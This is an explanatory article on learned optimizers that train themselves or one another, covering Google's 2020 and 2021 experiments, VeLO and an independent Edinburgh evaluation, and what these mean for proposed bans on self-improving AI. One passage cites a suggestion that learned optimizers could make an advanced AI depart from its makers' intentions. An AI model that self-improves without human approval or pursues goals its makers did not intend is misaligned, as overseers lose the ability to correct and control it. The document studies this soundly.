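# Learned optimizers and other AI systems that train or rewrite themselves, and what they imply for a ban on self-improving AI

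## How an optimizer can be learned, and how it can be applied to itself

Self-improving AI is a loose term for systems that help improve themselves or others of their kind. In ordinary machine learning, engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a model, and the model has no influence on how it is adjusted. A few research systems remove this separation. Some training procedures have trained procedures like themselves, some neural networks change all their own weights while they run, and one theoretical design, the Gödel machine, rewrites its own program once it has proved that the rewrite helps. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger case, in which each round of improvement also makes the system better at producing the next.

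### Parameters, loss and the update rule

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training usually starts with random parameter values. Engineers choose a loss, a number that falls as the network's answers get better, and use calculus to compute its gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise with a slight increase in each parameter. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every parameter a little against its gradient, and repeating this thousands of times or more.

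The optimizer is the procedure that makes these moves, and its update rule is the formula it applies at each one. For gradient descent the rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) − α · gradient,

where w(t) stands for the parameters at step t and α is the step size, also known as the learning rate. A small α wastes computing time, and a large one overshoots the low point and can throw the parameters further away at every step. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio considered it "often the single most important hyper-parameter" (a hyperparameter is a setting that someone picks before training), a verdict that *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) repeats.

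Most optimizers in use are refinements of this formula that people worked out by hand. Adam, the best known, keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step accordingly. Its variant AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), until a newer hand-designed rule, Muon, began to displace it in large training runs such as those for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Muon is advertised as reaching the same loss with about half the computing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) measured smaller gains on language models of 1.2 billion parameters, with a speed-up over AdamW of about 10% for a standard version of Muon and 20% to 30% for an improved one. Gains of that size save significant money in a large training run, but they also suggest how much room there may be to improve on a well-tuned existing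 rule.

### The learned optimizer and its two loops

A learned optimizer puts a small neural network where the hand-written formula was:

w(t+1) = w(t) + g(features; λ).

Here g is the small network, λ is its trained parameters, and the features are the information it receives. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* that gradient descent is the special case in which g only multiplies the gradient by −α. In the optimizer that Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues built at Google and described in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), the features include the gradient, the parameter's current value, running averages of past gradients over several time spans, and the loss on both training and held-out data. For each parameter, the network outputs two numbers, a and b, and the parameter changes by exp(a) · b.

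According to *Enhancing Fractional Gradient Descent with Learned Optimizers* (2025), an optimizer network large enough to take in a whole model at once is almost impossible to run, so researchers apply many copies of one small network, each handling a single parameter and all sharing the same weights λ. The same learned rule can therefore be applied to a model of any size, and to anything else that has parameters and a gradient.

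Finding a good λ takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learned optimizer works on an inner task, which is an ordinary training problem such as fitting an image classifier. w starts at random, g updates it for some number of steps, and the researchers record the loss. In the outer loop, they adjust λ to lower the average of the recorded losses across many tasks. The outer loop is called meta-training or outer-training, and the average is the meta-loss. Each adjustment to λ requires running the optimizer on a task for a while, so meta-training has tended to take a lot of compute.

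In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four small classification problems with 8-by-8-pixel images, using inner training runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The resulting rule outperformed a tuned AdamW at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in its meta-training. The researchers acknowledge that practitioners have hardly adopted learned optimizers, largely because such rules often fail on problems unlike those they were meta-trained on.

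The outer loop also needs a gradient, that of the meta-loss with respect to λ. Computing it exactly takes a lot of computation, because it means tracing the effect of λ through every step of the inner run. Metz and colleagues add that the meta-loss is so jagged that the exact gradient is a poor guide. They instead estimated the gradient with evolution strategies, a method that adds small random changes to λ, runs the inner tasks with each changed copy, and averages the changes, weighting each by the loss it led to. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) describes a paired form, in which each random change ε is both added to and subtracted from λ. The estimate is then the average of ε · [L(λ + ε) − L(λ − ε)] / (2σ²), where L is the meta-loss and σ² is the variance of the changes.

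The optimizer's parameters, λ, stay fixed once meta-training ends. Using the optimizer to train a model after that changes only the model's weights, w, so a learned optimizer does not improve itself in ordinary use.

### Turning the rule on itself

Meta-training is itself a training problem. It has parameters (λ), a loss (the meta-loss) and an estimated gradient, so it needs an optimizer of its own, and the usual choice for that job is Adam. Nothing in the mathematics requires a hand-designed rule there. Since g accepts any parameter that comes with a gradient, it accepts the entries of λ:

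λ(s+1) = λ(s) + g(features of λ; λ(s)).

A self-training optimizer is a learned optimizer that trains itself or other learned optimizers. Google researchers built two versions. In the first, from 2020, a finished optimizer trained new ones. In the second, described in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), a population of untrained optimizers trained one another.

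A simple example with made-up numbers and one learned parameter shows how such a loop behaves. The inner task has a single parameter w, which starts at 1, and the loss is ½w², so the gradient is w. The update rule is gradient descent with a learned step size, so λ is a single number, which starts at 0.1. One inner step takes w from 1 to 1 − λ and leaves a loss of ½(1 − λ)², which serves as the meta-loss. The best λ is 1, because w then reaches zero in one step.

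The gradient of this meta-loss with respect to λ is −(1 − λ). An ordinary outer loop with a fixed rate of 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 · (1 − λ) to λ at each update, which shrinks the distance to the best value by a tenth. The self-applied version uses λ as its own rate, so it adds λ · (1 − λ), which squares the distance at each update.

| Meta-training updates | Distance of λ from 1, fixed rate of 0.1 | Distance of λ from 1, λ as its own rate |
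|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.478 | 0.001 |

The two columns start the same because λ happens to start at 0.1. Then each improvement in λ makes the next one larger, and the self-applied rule gets as far in three updates as the fixed rule does in seven. By the definition above, this is recursive self-improvement, though only of a single number. It soon stops, because once λ reaches 1 the inner task takes one step, and no step size can do better. The feedback made λ reach this limit sooner but didn't change the limit, which depends only on the task.

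If the inner loss is changed to w², its gradient becomes 2w. The loss's curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes with w, is now 2 instead of 1. The best step size falls to 0.5, the meta-loss becomes (1 − 2λ)², and its gradient is −4(1 − 2λ). With a fixed outer rate of 0.1, λ goes from 0.1 to 0.42, 0.484 and 0.497 and settles near 0.5. The self-applied rule makes the same first move but then diverges, with λ going from 0.1 to 0.42, 0.69, −0.35, −2.75 and about −74.

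λ now sets the step size for both the inner task and its own training, and the two need different values. A value of 0.5 is perfect for the inner task, but the meta-loss curves much more sharply than the inner loss (its curvature is 8), so the step size suited to it is an eighth. When λ is close to 0.5, each self-applied update overshoots and leaves an error about three times as large on the other side. Once λ turns negative, the rule climbs the meta-loss and makes λ more negative still. A rule can therefore be very good for the task and bad for training itself, and success on ordinary inner tasks is weak evidence that it can train itself well.

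Self-reference is only part of the problem, because the fixed rate of 0.1 would also diverge if the curvature of the inner loss were 3. With a fixed outer rate, though, whoever runs the outer loop can see this and pick a smaller rate without changing the inner optimizer, whereas the self-applied rule uses one number for both loops.

### Step sizes that train themselves in practice

Researchers have been tuning step sizes by gradient descent for about 25 years, using a method called hypergradient descent. After each step, the method compares the new gradient with the previous one. If they point the same way, the step was too small and the method raises the step size α. If they point in opposite directions, the step was too large and the method lowers α. A person sets the hyper-step size, which controls how fast α changes, so this method corresponds to the fixed-rate column of the table.

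Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, gave the first rigorous convergence analysis of the method, and their results follow the same pattern as the toy example. On a quadratic loss, the ideal step is the inverse of the curvature, which reaches the optimum in one move from any starting point (hence the values 1 and 0.5 above). Convergence keeps speeding up as the method learns that step. But the plain method is also unstable. In one of their runs the loss rose to 10^30 before coming down, and most users would have stopped the run long before then. They explain this as a warm-up phase, in which the damage from bad steps accumulates until the method has learned a good enough step. One of their remedies is a "null step", which discards any move that fails to lower the loss. Another is to adjust the step with a more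 careful algorithm than plain gradient descent.

A further precaution, already common in this literature, is to divide the gradient for the step size by the square of the ordinary gradient, which cancels the units of the loss. In the failing example, this means dividing by 4. The self-applied update becomes λ + λ(1 − 2λ), and λ then goes through 0.1, 0.18, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.49 and converges on 0.5. The loop can change only λ, so someone who understood the scaling had to add the division.

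Another optimizer can tune the hyper-step size, and yet another can tune that optimizer's step size. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, built such towers and tested them on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy after one pass through the data. Adding a second layer of gradient descent to adjust the step size raised accuracy to 88.4%. Using Adam to tune Adam's own settings raised its accuracy from 91.1% to 94.4%. Much of the improvement came from correcting a poor starting value. The first tower ended with a step size of 0.145, and plain gradient descent that started at 0.145 did slightly better than the tower (88.8%). Each added layer, up to five or six, made the result roughly ten times less sensitive to the top step size, which still has to be chosen by hand. Every tower did badly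 when that value started above 100.

Celo2's network learns only the form of the update, and the user sets the step size. Moudgil and colleagues credit much of Celo2's success on large models to this separation. They note that its predecessor, which also learned a step-size schedule, failed to carry over to large tasks.

### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

In the step-size example, only λ could change. The loss, the starting point and the form of the rule (always λ times the gradient) were the fixed part, meaning whatever people set and the system cannot alter. The rule could never turn into a different optimizer such as Adam, however long the loop ran. The systems that people describe as improving themselves differ mostly in what is fixed.

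A self-training optimizer learns a rule with thousands of parameters instead of one, but people still choose the architecture of g, the inner tasks and the meta-loss. Any benefit to models is also indirect, because the system improves a training procedure, and a model benefits only when someone trains it with that procedure.

A self-referential weight matrix is a neural network layer whose weights compute changes to all of those same weights while the network runs. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) contrasts this with an ordinary network, where a fixed learning algorithm updates the weights, so the researcher has settled part of the learning behaviour in advance. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022), the layer responds to each new input by producing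 its normal output, plus a learning rate and two patterns that determine how its weights will change. Gradient descent sets only the initial weights. The matrix then keeps changing itself, including the part that computes the changes, but the researchers' equations for turning those patterns into a weight change stay fixed.

A program that rewrites its own code can in principle change much more of itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The program makes the rewrite only after the searcher finds such a proof. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself. People supply the utility function, a set of axioms about the hardware and the environment, and the initial code. Some recent coding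 agents also edit their own source code, but they rely on tests instead of proofs.

These differences matter for proposals to ban self-improving AI. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international dialogues among scientists called IDAIS, holds that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance. Whether that covers an optimizer, a weight matrix or a program depends on what counts as "itself". *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, and avoids the word "itself". It could cover a better optimizer whether a person, another program or the optimizer itself produced it.

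## Google's 2020 and 2021 experiments with optimizers that train optimizers

The step-size example involved learning a single number. In 2020, Metz and colleagues at Google used a learned optimizer with thousands of parameters to train others like it. This was the last test in a project that aimed to build an optimizer that works on many kinds of model without anyone choosing a step size or other settings.

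### The optimizer of 2020

A neural network's parameters come in blocks called tensors, such as the matrix of weights between two layers. For each tensor, the 2020 optimizer runs an LSTM, a kind of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The LSTM receives summary statistics about the tensor, such as its shape and the size and spread of its weights and recent gradients. It also receives the training loss and, every tenth step, the loss on held-out data. It passes 17 numbers to a much smaller network, which runs once for each parameter and computes the a and b in the update exp(a) · b. The small network also sends numbers back to the LSTM, and the LSTMs of different tensors exchange numbers, so what happens in one part of a model can affect the updates in another. In Adam, by contrast, each parameter's step depends only on that parameter's own gradients. The 2020 optimizer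 stores more than five times as much per parameter in memory as Adam does.

The researchers meta-trained this optimizer on about 6,000 inner tasks, including small image classifiers, language models, autoencoders (networks that compress data and reconstruct it) and simple functions of two variables. Every task had to run in under 100 milliseconds per step, which ruled out the large models that people most want to train, so the small tasks served as stand-ins for them. Optimizers trained on more tasks did better on tasks not used in their training.

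Meta-training used evolution strategies on 1,024 workers, each with many CPU cores. Each worker drew a task and sent its gradient estimate to a central machine, which combined the estimates and used Adam to update λ. Each run covered 240 to 360 steps at first. When progress stalled, the researchers picked several candidates by hand from the results and continued with longer runs of up to 10,000 steps. They needed several because optimizers with equal scores responded differently to the longer runs, and the researchers did not know why. Training a learned optimizer at this scale took about 60,000 CPU cores for a month and around 200 megawatt-hours of electricity.

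The table below gives scores on 100 tasks that the researchers drew from the same distribution as the meta-training tasks but did not use in meta-training. Lower scores are better.

| Optimizer | Runs per task | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | 1 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
| Adam, one step size for all tasks | 1 | 0.262 | 0.093 |
| Adam, step size tuned for each task | 14 | 0.152 | 0.063 |
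| Adam variant, best of ten settings from a prepared list | 10 | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| Adam with eight settings tuned for each task | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.029 |

The learned optimizer, run once per task without tuning, beat Adam with a step size tuned for each task. Its median score equalled that of a search through 1,000 combinations of eight settings. But ten tries from a prepared list had a better mean score, which suggests that the learned optimizer did badly on a minority of tasks. It roughly matched tuned Adam on one larger image classifier and did slightly worse on another. It also diverged on some networks that were very different from those it was meta-trained on.

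The learned optimizer had a tendency that nobody had programmed. On the loss ½(x − y)², every point on the line x = y is equally good, and Adam goes to the nearest one. The learned optimizer also heads for the line but drifts along it towards (0, 0), as if the loss included a penalty for large weights. The researchers had no good way to find out what other tendencies it had. They mentioned a suggestion by Evan Hubinger and others that learned optimizers could make an advanced AI depart from what its makers intended, though they saw no immediate danger of this in their own work.

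### A finished optimizer trains new ones

For the final test, Metz and colleagues froze the finished optimizer's parameters and used it in place of Adam in the outer loop, to meta-train new optimizers of the same design from random parameters. For comparison, they also trained such optimizers with Adam at two step sizes, the one they had used for the original and the one that worked best in a run of this length.

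Over 10,000 meta-training updates, the new optimizers improved about as fast with the learned optimizer as with Adam. The researchers called this generalization unexpectedly effective because none of the 6,000 tasks resembled training an optimizer.

As in the step-size example, the result depended on a person controlling the scale of the gradients from outside the loop. The researchers wrote a rule that clipped each entry of the estimated gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. Without it, the learned optimizer made no progress. Adam had needed the same clipping in the original meta-training, but the researchers had expected the learned optimizer to manage without it because it already contained a clipping step with trained settings.

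Beyond 10,000 updates, the new optimizers got worse, and the longer curves in the paper's appendix show the training diverging. The finished optimizer had trained on runs of at most 10,000 steps, so later updates took it outside that range. Metz and colleagues suggest that it would need longer inner runs in its meta-training. That would add to an already large amount of computation, because every extra inner step has to run on many tasks at each update of λ.

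The experiment tested whether a learned optimizer could replace Adam in the outer loop, and for 10,000 updates it could. This was not recursive self-improvement, because the test covered only one round of training, the trainer itself did not change, and the researchers report no attempt to use the new optimizers to train a third generation.

### The comparison with a compiler

Metz and colleagues compare this result to the moment when a compiler is first complete enough to compile itself. A compiler is a program that translates human-written source code into instructions that a machine can run. Programmers can write a compiler in the same language that it translates. In 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language LISP in LISP. They first ran it inside an existing LISP interpreter, a program that executes source code directly, and improved it until it could translate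 its own source. Programmers call such a compiler self-hosting, and C, Go, Rust and many other languages now have one.

The comparison fits in two respects. A self-hosting compiler has to be general enough to compile a large, complicated program, its own source code, and the 2020 optimizer had to handle a training problem unlike those it was made for. Both also needed an outside tool to get started. Hart and Levin used the interpreter, and the Google group used Adam.

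The compiler comparison is weaker when it comes to improvement. A compiler's source code determines what the compiler does, so compiling that source again does not change its behavior. Programmers check for bugs by building the compiler with itself twice and looking for differences between the two results. New features come from people who edit the source. The result of meta-training is not fixed in this way, because a new optimizer starts from random parameters and may end up better or worse than its trainer. Self-hosting is therefore a good analogy for how general the 2020 optimizer was, but it gives little reason to expect that repeating the process would produce better and better optimizers.

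### Ten random optimizers train one another

The 2020 optimizer was still trained with Adam. In 2021, Metz and colleagues tried to do without any hand-designed optimizer, even at the start. They used a form of population-based training, a method for tuning hyperparameters that DeepMind researchers had introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). In the original method, many models train side by side with different settings. From time to time, the software replaces the weights and settings of a model that is doing badly with those of a better one, then changes the copied settings slightly or draws new ones. Gradient descent or a similar hand-designed rule trains the models between these replacements.

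The Google group replaced that hand-designed rule with the population of learned optimizers. The most important setting for each optimizer became which of the others trained it.

1. The researchers created ten learned optimizers with random parameters and gave each one a trainer, drawn at random from the population.
2. Each optimizer worked on inner tasks for a stretch of 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps. Its trainer then used the gradient from that stretch to update its parameters, and this repeated many times.
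3. About every three hours, the software picked two optimizers at random and compared them on 100 tasks from the meta-training set.
4. The winner's parameters replaced the loser's, and the winner's trainer came with them.
5. With a probability of 50%, the software then drew a different trainer at random from the population. With a probability of 10%, it drew a new length for the stretches.

The comparisons tested how well an optimizer did on ordinary tasks, and did not directly test how well it trained others. A good trainer gained influence because the optimizers it trained tended to win, and each win copied the pairing of optimizer and trainer. The random draws in the last step gave other trainers a chance, including those that had improved since the previous draw.

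The population ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 CPU cores. At first, the optimizers diverged or learned slowly, as expected with random update rules. After several days they matched Adam with a single step size for all tasks. Progress then sped up, and by the end they outperformed Adam with a step size tuned for each task. Metz and colleagues describe a positive feedback loop in which better optimizers train the population faster and so produce better optimizers. They present the system as one of the first in machine learning to speed up its own learning by training itself.

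The 2021 population beat tuned Adam on tasks from the same distribution it trained on, and the researchers report no results on held-out tasks. The 2020 results suggest this could matter. That optimizer's mean score, where lower is better, rose from 0.077 on its meta-training tasks to 0.113 on held-out ones, while tuned Adam stayed at about 0.15 on both. The 2020 optimizer still beat Adam on the held-out tasks, but the published results don't show whether the 2021 population would have.

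Self-training also took a lot of compute. If the whole cluster was busy for ten days, the run used nearly 14,000 core-years, compared with roughly 5,000 for the 2020 optimizer, although the later run trained ten optimizers at once. The researchers put more weight on another benefit, that such a method could save people research and engineering work.

### What people fixed in each experiment

The two experiments differ most in whether the trainer could change. The table lists what the researchers set and what the running system could alter.

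| Component | 2020 self-training test | 2021 population |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the optimizer network | Fixed | Fixed, and based on the 2020 design |
| Inner tasks and meta-loss | Fixed | Fixed |
| Parameters of the trainer | Fixed, after earlier training with Adam | Changed throughout the run |
| Who trains whom | Fixed | Changed by random draws and copying |
| Rule for comparing and copying | None | Fixed |
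| Length of inner runs | Fixed | Changed, among four lengths that people chose |
| Gradient clipping | Fixed at ±0.1 | Not reported |

In the 2020 test, the optimizer that did the training was also fixed. It trained other optimizers of its kind, but this could not make it a better trainer. Researchers also set by hand the five time spans it used for running averages of past gradients. The 2021 system could change its trainers, and people did not make the individual updates. They still chose the tasks, the loss, the form of the network and the selection rule that spread good optimizers through the population.

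It's also unclear what counts as the self-improving system in the 2021 experiment. The researchers had optimizers train other optimizers, so the population of ten improved itself, but no single optimizer did. A rule against systems that improve themselves would cover this experiment only if "system" meant all ten together.

### Whether the 2021 curves show a feedback loop

The published graph tracks the performance of the ten optimizers during the run, with lines that mark how well Adam does on the same inner tasks. These lines show how good the trained optimizers were, but not how fast the same ten would have improved if Adam had trained them. Metz and colleagues report no such run, so the 2021 experiment provides data for only the self-applied column of the step-size table.

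Some feedback almost certainly took place. The trainers began as random rules that could barely train anything, and they belonged to the population that improved. Unless all the improvement came from copying the winners, later updates must have been more useful than early ones because the trainers had become better. The experiment also showed that a population can get from random rules to good ones without a hand-designed optimizer, which was not certain beforehand.

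It is much less certain how much the feedback contributed. Learning curves often start slowly and then speed up, and a run with Adam in the outer loop might have done the same. Adam would also have been a competent trainer from the first hour, so the acceleration may have been mostly random trainers catching up to that level. The 2020 test gives some support to this reading, because in it a finished learned optimizer trained new ones only about as well as Adam did. To matter in practice, the feedback would have to make the trainers better than the best hand-designed rule, and the published curves don't measure whether it did.

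Selection could also account for part of the speed-up. *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (Lu, Towers and Foerster, 2023) proves in a simple setting that evolving a population also improves the parameters that control how it learns, the parameters that control how those change, and so on, although nobody optimizes them directly. The 2021 procedure copied winners along with their trainers, so it selected for fast improvement as well as good performance. This selection is a kind of feedback, but it depends on a comparison rule that people wrote, and it might have helped even if the trainers' own updates had contributed little.

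Three extra runs could have distinguished between these explanations: one with Adam as the trainer for the whole population, one with trainers that never changed, and one that replaced the trainers' updates with random noise but kept the same selection rule. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons on smaller systems.

*Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2022) includes the first two. Its system is a learned evolution strategy with fewer than 500 parameters, which proposes candidate solutions and uses only their scores, without gradients. In its self-training form, it starts with random parameters and searches for better values for them. Whenever a candidate scores higher than before, the best candidate becomes the new search rule. The researchers compared this with CMA-ES, a well-known hand-designed method, and with a learned rule they had trained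 earlier and then frozen.

The frozen rule raised the training score fastest, but the optimizer it produced did not carry over to simulated robot-control tasks. CMA-ES, the hand-designed trainer, and the self-training loop both produced optimizers that did, so self-training from a random start was a workable alternative to CMA-ES. The researchers speculate that having to be useful for its own further training keeps a rule from fitting its training tasks too closely.

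Kirsch and Schmidhuber ran a version of the third comparison with a network that changes its own weights. They kept the selection of better versions but replaced the network's changes to itself with random noise of a tuned size. On a simple choice between two options, noise did just as well, so selection alone was enough. On the harder problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network that modified itself improved faster. Self-modification might also have added something beyond selection in the 2021 population, whose tasks were far more varied, but a small control problem is weak evidence about a system of that size.

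The missing run would take much less compute today. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) meta-trained each of their optimizers in under seven hours on one high-end GPU, so ten would need less than 70 GPU-hours. They also note that learned optimizers often still cannot compete with hand-designed ones. A test of self-training would need to include the best hand-designed optimizers as trainers, since a self-training loop could improve on its random starting point and still be slower than the ordinary method.

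Metz later became more cautious. In *VeLO* (2022), he, Harrison and colleagues judged that the optimizers from both experiments were not reliable enough to take over meta-training completely.

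## VeLO, a larger learned optimizer that could not retrain itself

In 2022, Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google scaled up their 2020 optimizer, using about a thousand times as many tasks and a hundred times as much compute. They called the result VeLO, for "versatile learned optimizer". They wanted it to work on any new model without tuning. They also hoped it could train later learned optimizers, including ones with the same design as VeLO, and they added tasks of this kind to its meta-training.

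### How VeLO works and what it cost

Like the 2020 optimizer, VeLO runs an LSTM for each tensor and a much smaller network for each parameter. The 2020 optimizer's LSTM gave the small network extra inputs. VeLO's LSTM instead sets the small network's weights, which makes it a hypernetwork. It does this by mixing many sets of weights learned in meta-training. The small network can then behave differently for each tensor while staying tiny (two layers of four units), which matters because it runs once for every parameter at every step.

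The LSTM also receives the fraction of the training run completed, so the user must state at the start how many steps the run will last. The meta-loss was the loss at the end of each inner run, whereas most earlier work had used the average over the run. VeLO learned to increase its step sizes quickly at the start and shrink them later. The loss can stall or rise in the middle of a run, and it often falls sharply just before the end.

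Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, for a total of roughly 4,000 TPU-months. In the Celo2 paper, Moudgil and colleagues put this at about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The researchers used Adam to update VeLO's parameters and often changed the settings during the run. They began with batches of 131,072 inner tasks per update, then moved to larger inner tasks and batches of 40,960. When they saw divergence on their test tasks, they doubled the batch size and went back to an earlier saved version. Later they found that VeLO did badly on long runs, so they raised the maximum length of inner runs from 20,000 to 200,000 steps. They describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate, and they could do only one run at full scale.

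### Large speed-ups on most tasks and severe failures on a few

To measure speed, the researchers used VeLO to train 83 small models for 10,000 steps each, then worked out how many steps Adam, with a tuned step size, would need to reach the same loss. Each model trains in under an hour on one chip. VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83, more than four times as fast on about half and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the models, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a more elaborate variant of Adam.

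A wider set of 109 tasks adds some less typical problems, including the training of small learned optimizers. The table below gives speed-ups on this set relative to Adam with a tuned step size. The last column averages the amount of training needed relative to Adam, so an optimizer twice as fast as Adam on a task scores 0.5 there. This average excludes the extra runs used for tuning. The researchers capped speed-ups at 30 and the relative amount of training at 10.

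| Optimizer | Runs per task | Mean speed-up | Median speed-up | Speed-up at the 5th percentile | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 7.10 | 3.25 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| The 2020 learned optimizer | 1 | 3.39 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 2.41 |
| Adam, one step size for all tasks | 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 2.68 |
| Adam variant, best of ten settings from a prepared list | 10 | 3.76 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
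| NAdamW, best of 1,000 settings | 1,000 | 7.74 | 2.70 | 1.47 | 0.35 |

VeLO was by far the best choice for someone who could train each model only once. Its mean speed-up was seven, but it failed so badly on a few tasks that it needed about as much training on average as tuned Adam. At the 5th percentile, 10,000 steps of VeLO achieved only as much as about 300 steps of tuned Adam. The prepared list of ten settings had a lower mean speed-up but rarely failed, so it needed less training on average.

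VeLO also fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Very few of its meta-training tasks used models even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable and did worse than untuned Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer, even with batches four times as large. Its results also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the length of its longest meta-training runs.

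### An independent test at Edinburgh

Rezk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Edinburgh, tested VeLO on four workloads from MLCommons, an industry group that runs machine-learning benchmarks. The workloads were an image classifier, a network that predicts properties of molecules, a model that reconstructs MRI scans, and a recommendation model trained on a large advertising dataset. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers: Adam, two of its variants (NAdam and NAdamW), and two forms of gradient descent with momentum (heavy ball and Nesterov). The researchers chose default settings for these five once and did not tune them.

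The main test measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target. The researchers gave each workload a time budget and set the target at the best optimizer's median result after 75% of that time. They set one target for training data and another for validation data, which the model does not train on. To calculate a speed score, they divided each optimizer's time by the fastest time on the same workload. They then took the share of workloads on which this ratio was below a cut-off, and averaged that share over a range of cut-offs. An optimizer that is fastest on every workload scores 1.

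| Optimizer | Training targets reached, out of 4 | Speed score, training | Validation targets reached, out of 4 | Speed score, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Heavy ball and Nesterov | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, told the full number of steps | 1 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the steps | 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.74 |

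Adam reached every training target fastest, even though VeLO was designed to reduce training loss. But VeLO reached more validation targets than any other optimizer. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of the models were overfitting, or fitting their training data so closely that they got worse on new data. VeLO lowered the training loss less and took fewer steps in the same time. This may have protected its models from overfitting, in which case its good validation scores were partly due to weaker optimization.

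In a second test, every optimizer ran for the same number of steps. VeLO ended with the lowest training loss on the molecule workload and the lowest validation loss on the image classifier, but no optimizer was best on every workload.

Google's researchers presented VeLO as having no settings to tune, but Rezk and colleagues found that the number of training steps given to it is effectively one. When given the full number, VeLO reached the training target on the molecule workload but missed it on the recommendation model. When given 75% of that number, it missed the molecule target but reached the recommendation one. Many hand-designed schedules also require the length of a run in advance, so this weakness is not specific to VeLO, but users may have to try several values.

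### Why the two evaluations disagree

One reason is the choice of optimizers to compare VeLO with. In Google's main comparison, Adam kept the same step size throughout each run. Rezk and colleagues gave Adam and its variants a schedule that raises the step size at the start and then gradually lowers it, which usually helps. Metz and colleagues also report a comparison with stronger baselines, some of which use such schedules. Against these, VeLO's median speed-up falls from 3.25 to 2.18, and its 10th-percentile speed-up falls from 1.20 to 0.79, so it is slower than the baselines on at least a tenth of the tasks.

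The measures also differ. Google measured speed-ups in steps and compared losses at the end of VeLO's run, just after VeLO's loss makes its final drop. The Edinburgh test mostly uses clock time and records when each optimizer first reaches a target. This puts VeLO at a disadvantage when it is set for the full number of steps, because its final drop comes at the end of the budget, while the schedules of Adam and its variants finish at about 75%. The version of VeLO set for 75% of the steps avoids this problem, but it also reached only one training target.

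How much the similarity of the tasks matters is less clear. The 83 models in Google's main test resemble those in VeLO's meta-training, and Rezk and colleagues give this as one reason for VeLO's better results there. But in an appendix they say they chose their own workloads to be as close as possible to VeLO's training tasks. Both could be true if VeLO had seen similar kinds of network in meta-training, but only much smaller ones. Their test did not separate the effect of the kind of network from the effect of its size.

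The evaluations' results differ even on the two workloads they share. Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with 20 random settings of Adam on six MLCommons workloads. VeLO matched or beat the best setting on five and did about as well as the median setting on the sixth, the molecule workload. In Rezk and colleagues' test, VeLO got its best training result on that workload. On the image classifier, Metz and colleagues found VeLO as good as the best Adam run, whereas Rezk and colleagues measured a final training loss more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047). The outcome seems to depend heavily on details such as run length and the rival optimizers' settings.

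Google's results are good evidence that VeLO saves tuning on small models of familiar kinds. Results on four workloads show that it does not reliably beat Adam with default settings, though four are too few to estimate how VeLO does on average.

### VeLO as a trainer of other optimizers

Metz and colleagues report that VeLO struggled on two groups of tasks among the 109. One group involved training a learned optimizer, and the other used noisy gradient estimates from evolution strategies. Retraining VeLO means training a learned optimizer with estimates of this kind.

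In an appendix to the paper, the researchers describe first using VeLO to train small optimizers that each had to handle only one image-classification task. These had older, simpler designs, with one small network for every parameter and no LSTM. In three tests, the researchers estimated the gradients with evolution strategies. VeLO did at least as well as tuned Adam in two, though not as well as heavily tuned NAdamW, and it diverged in the third. In five more tests, they computed the gradients exactly, which tends to make meta-training less stable. VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam in all five, but training was much more erratic.

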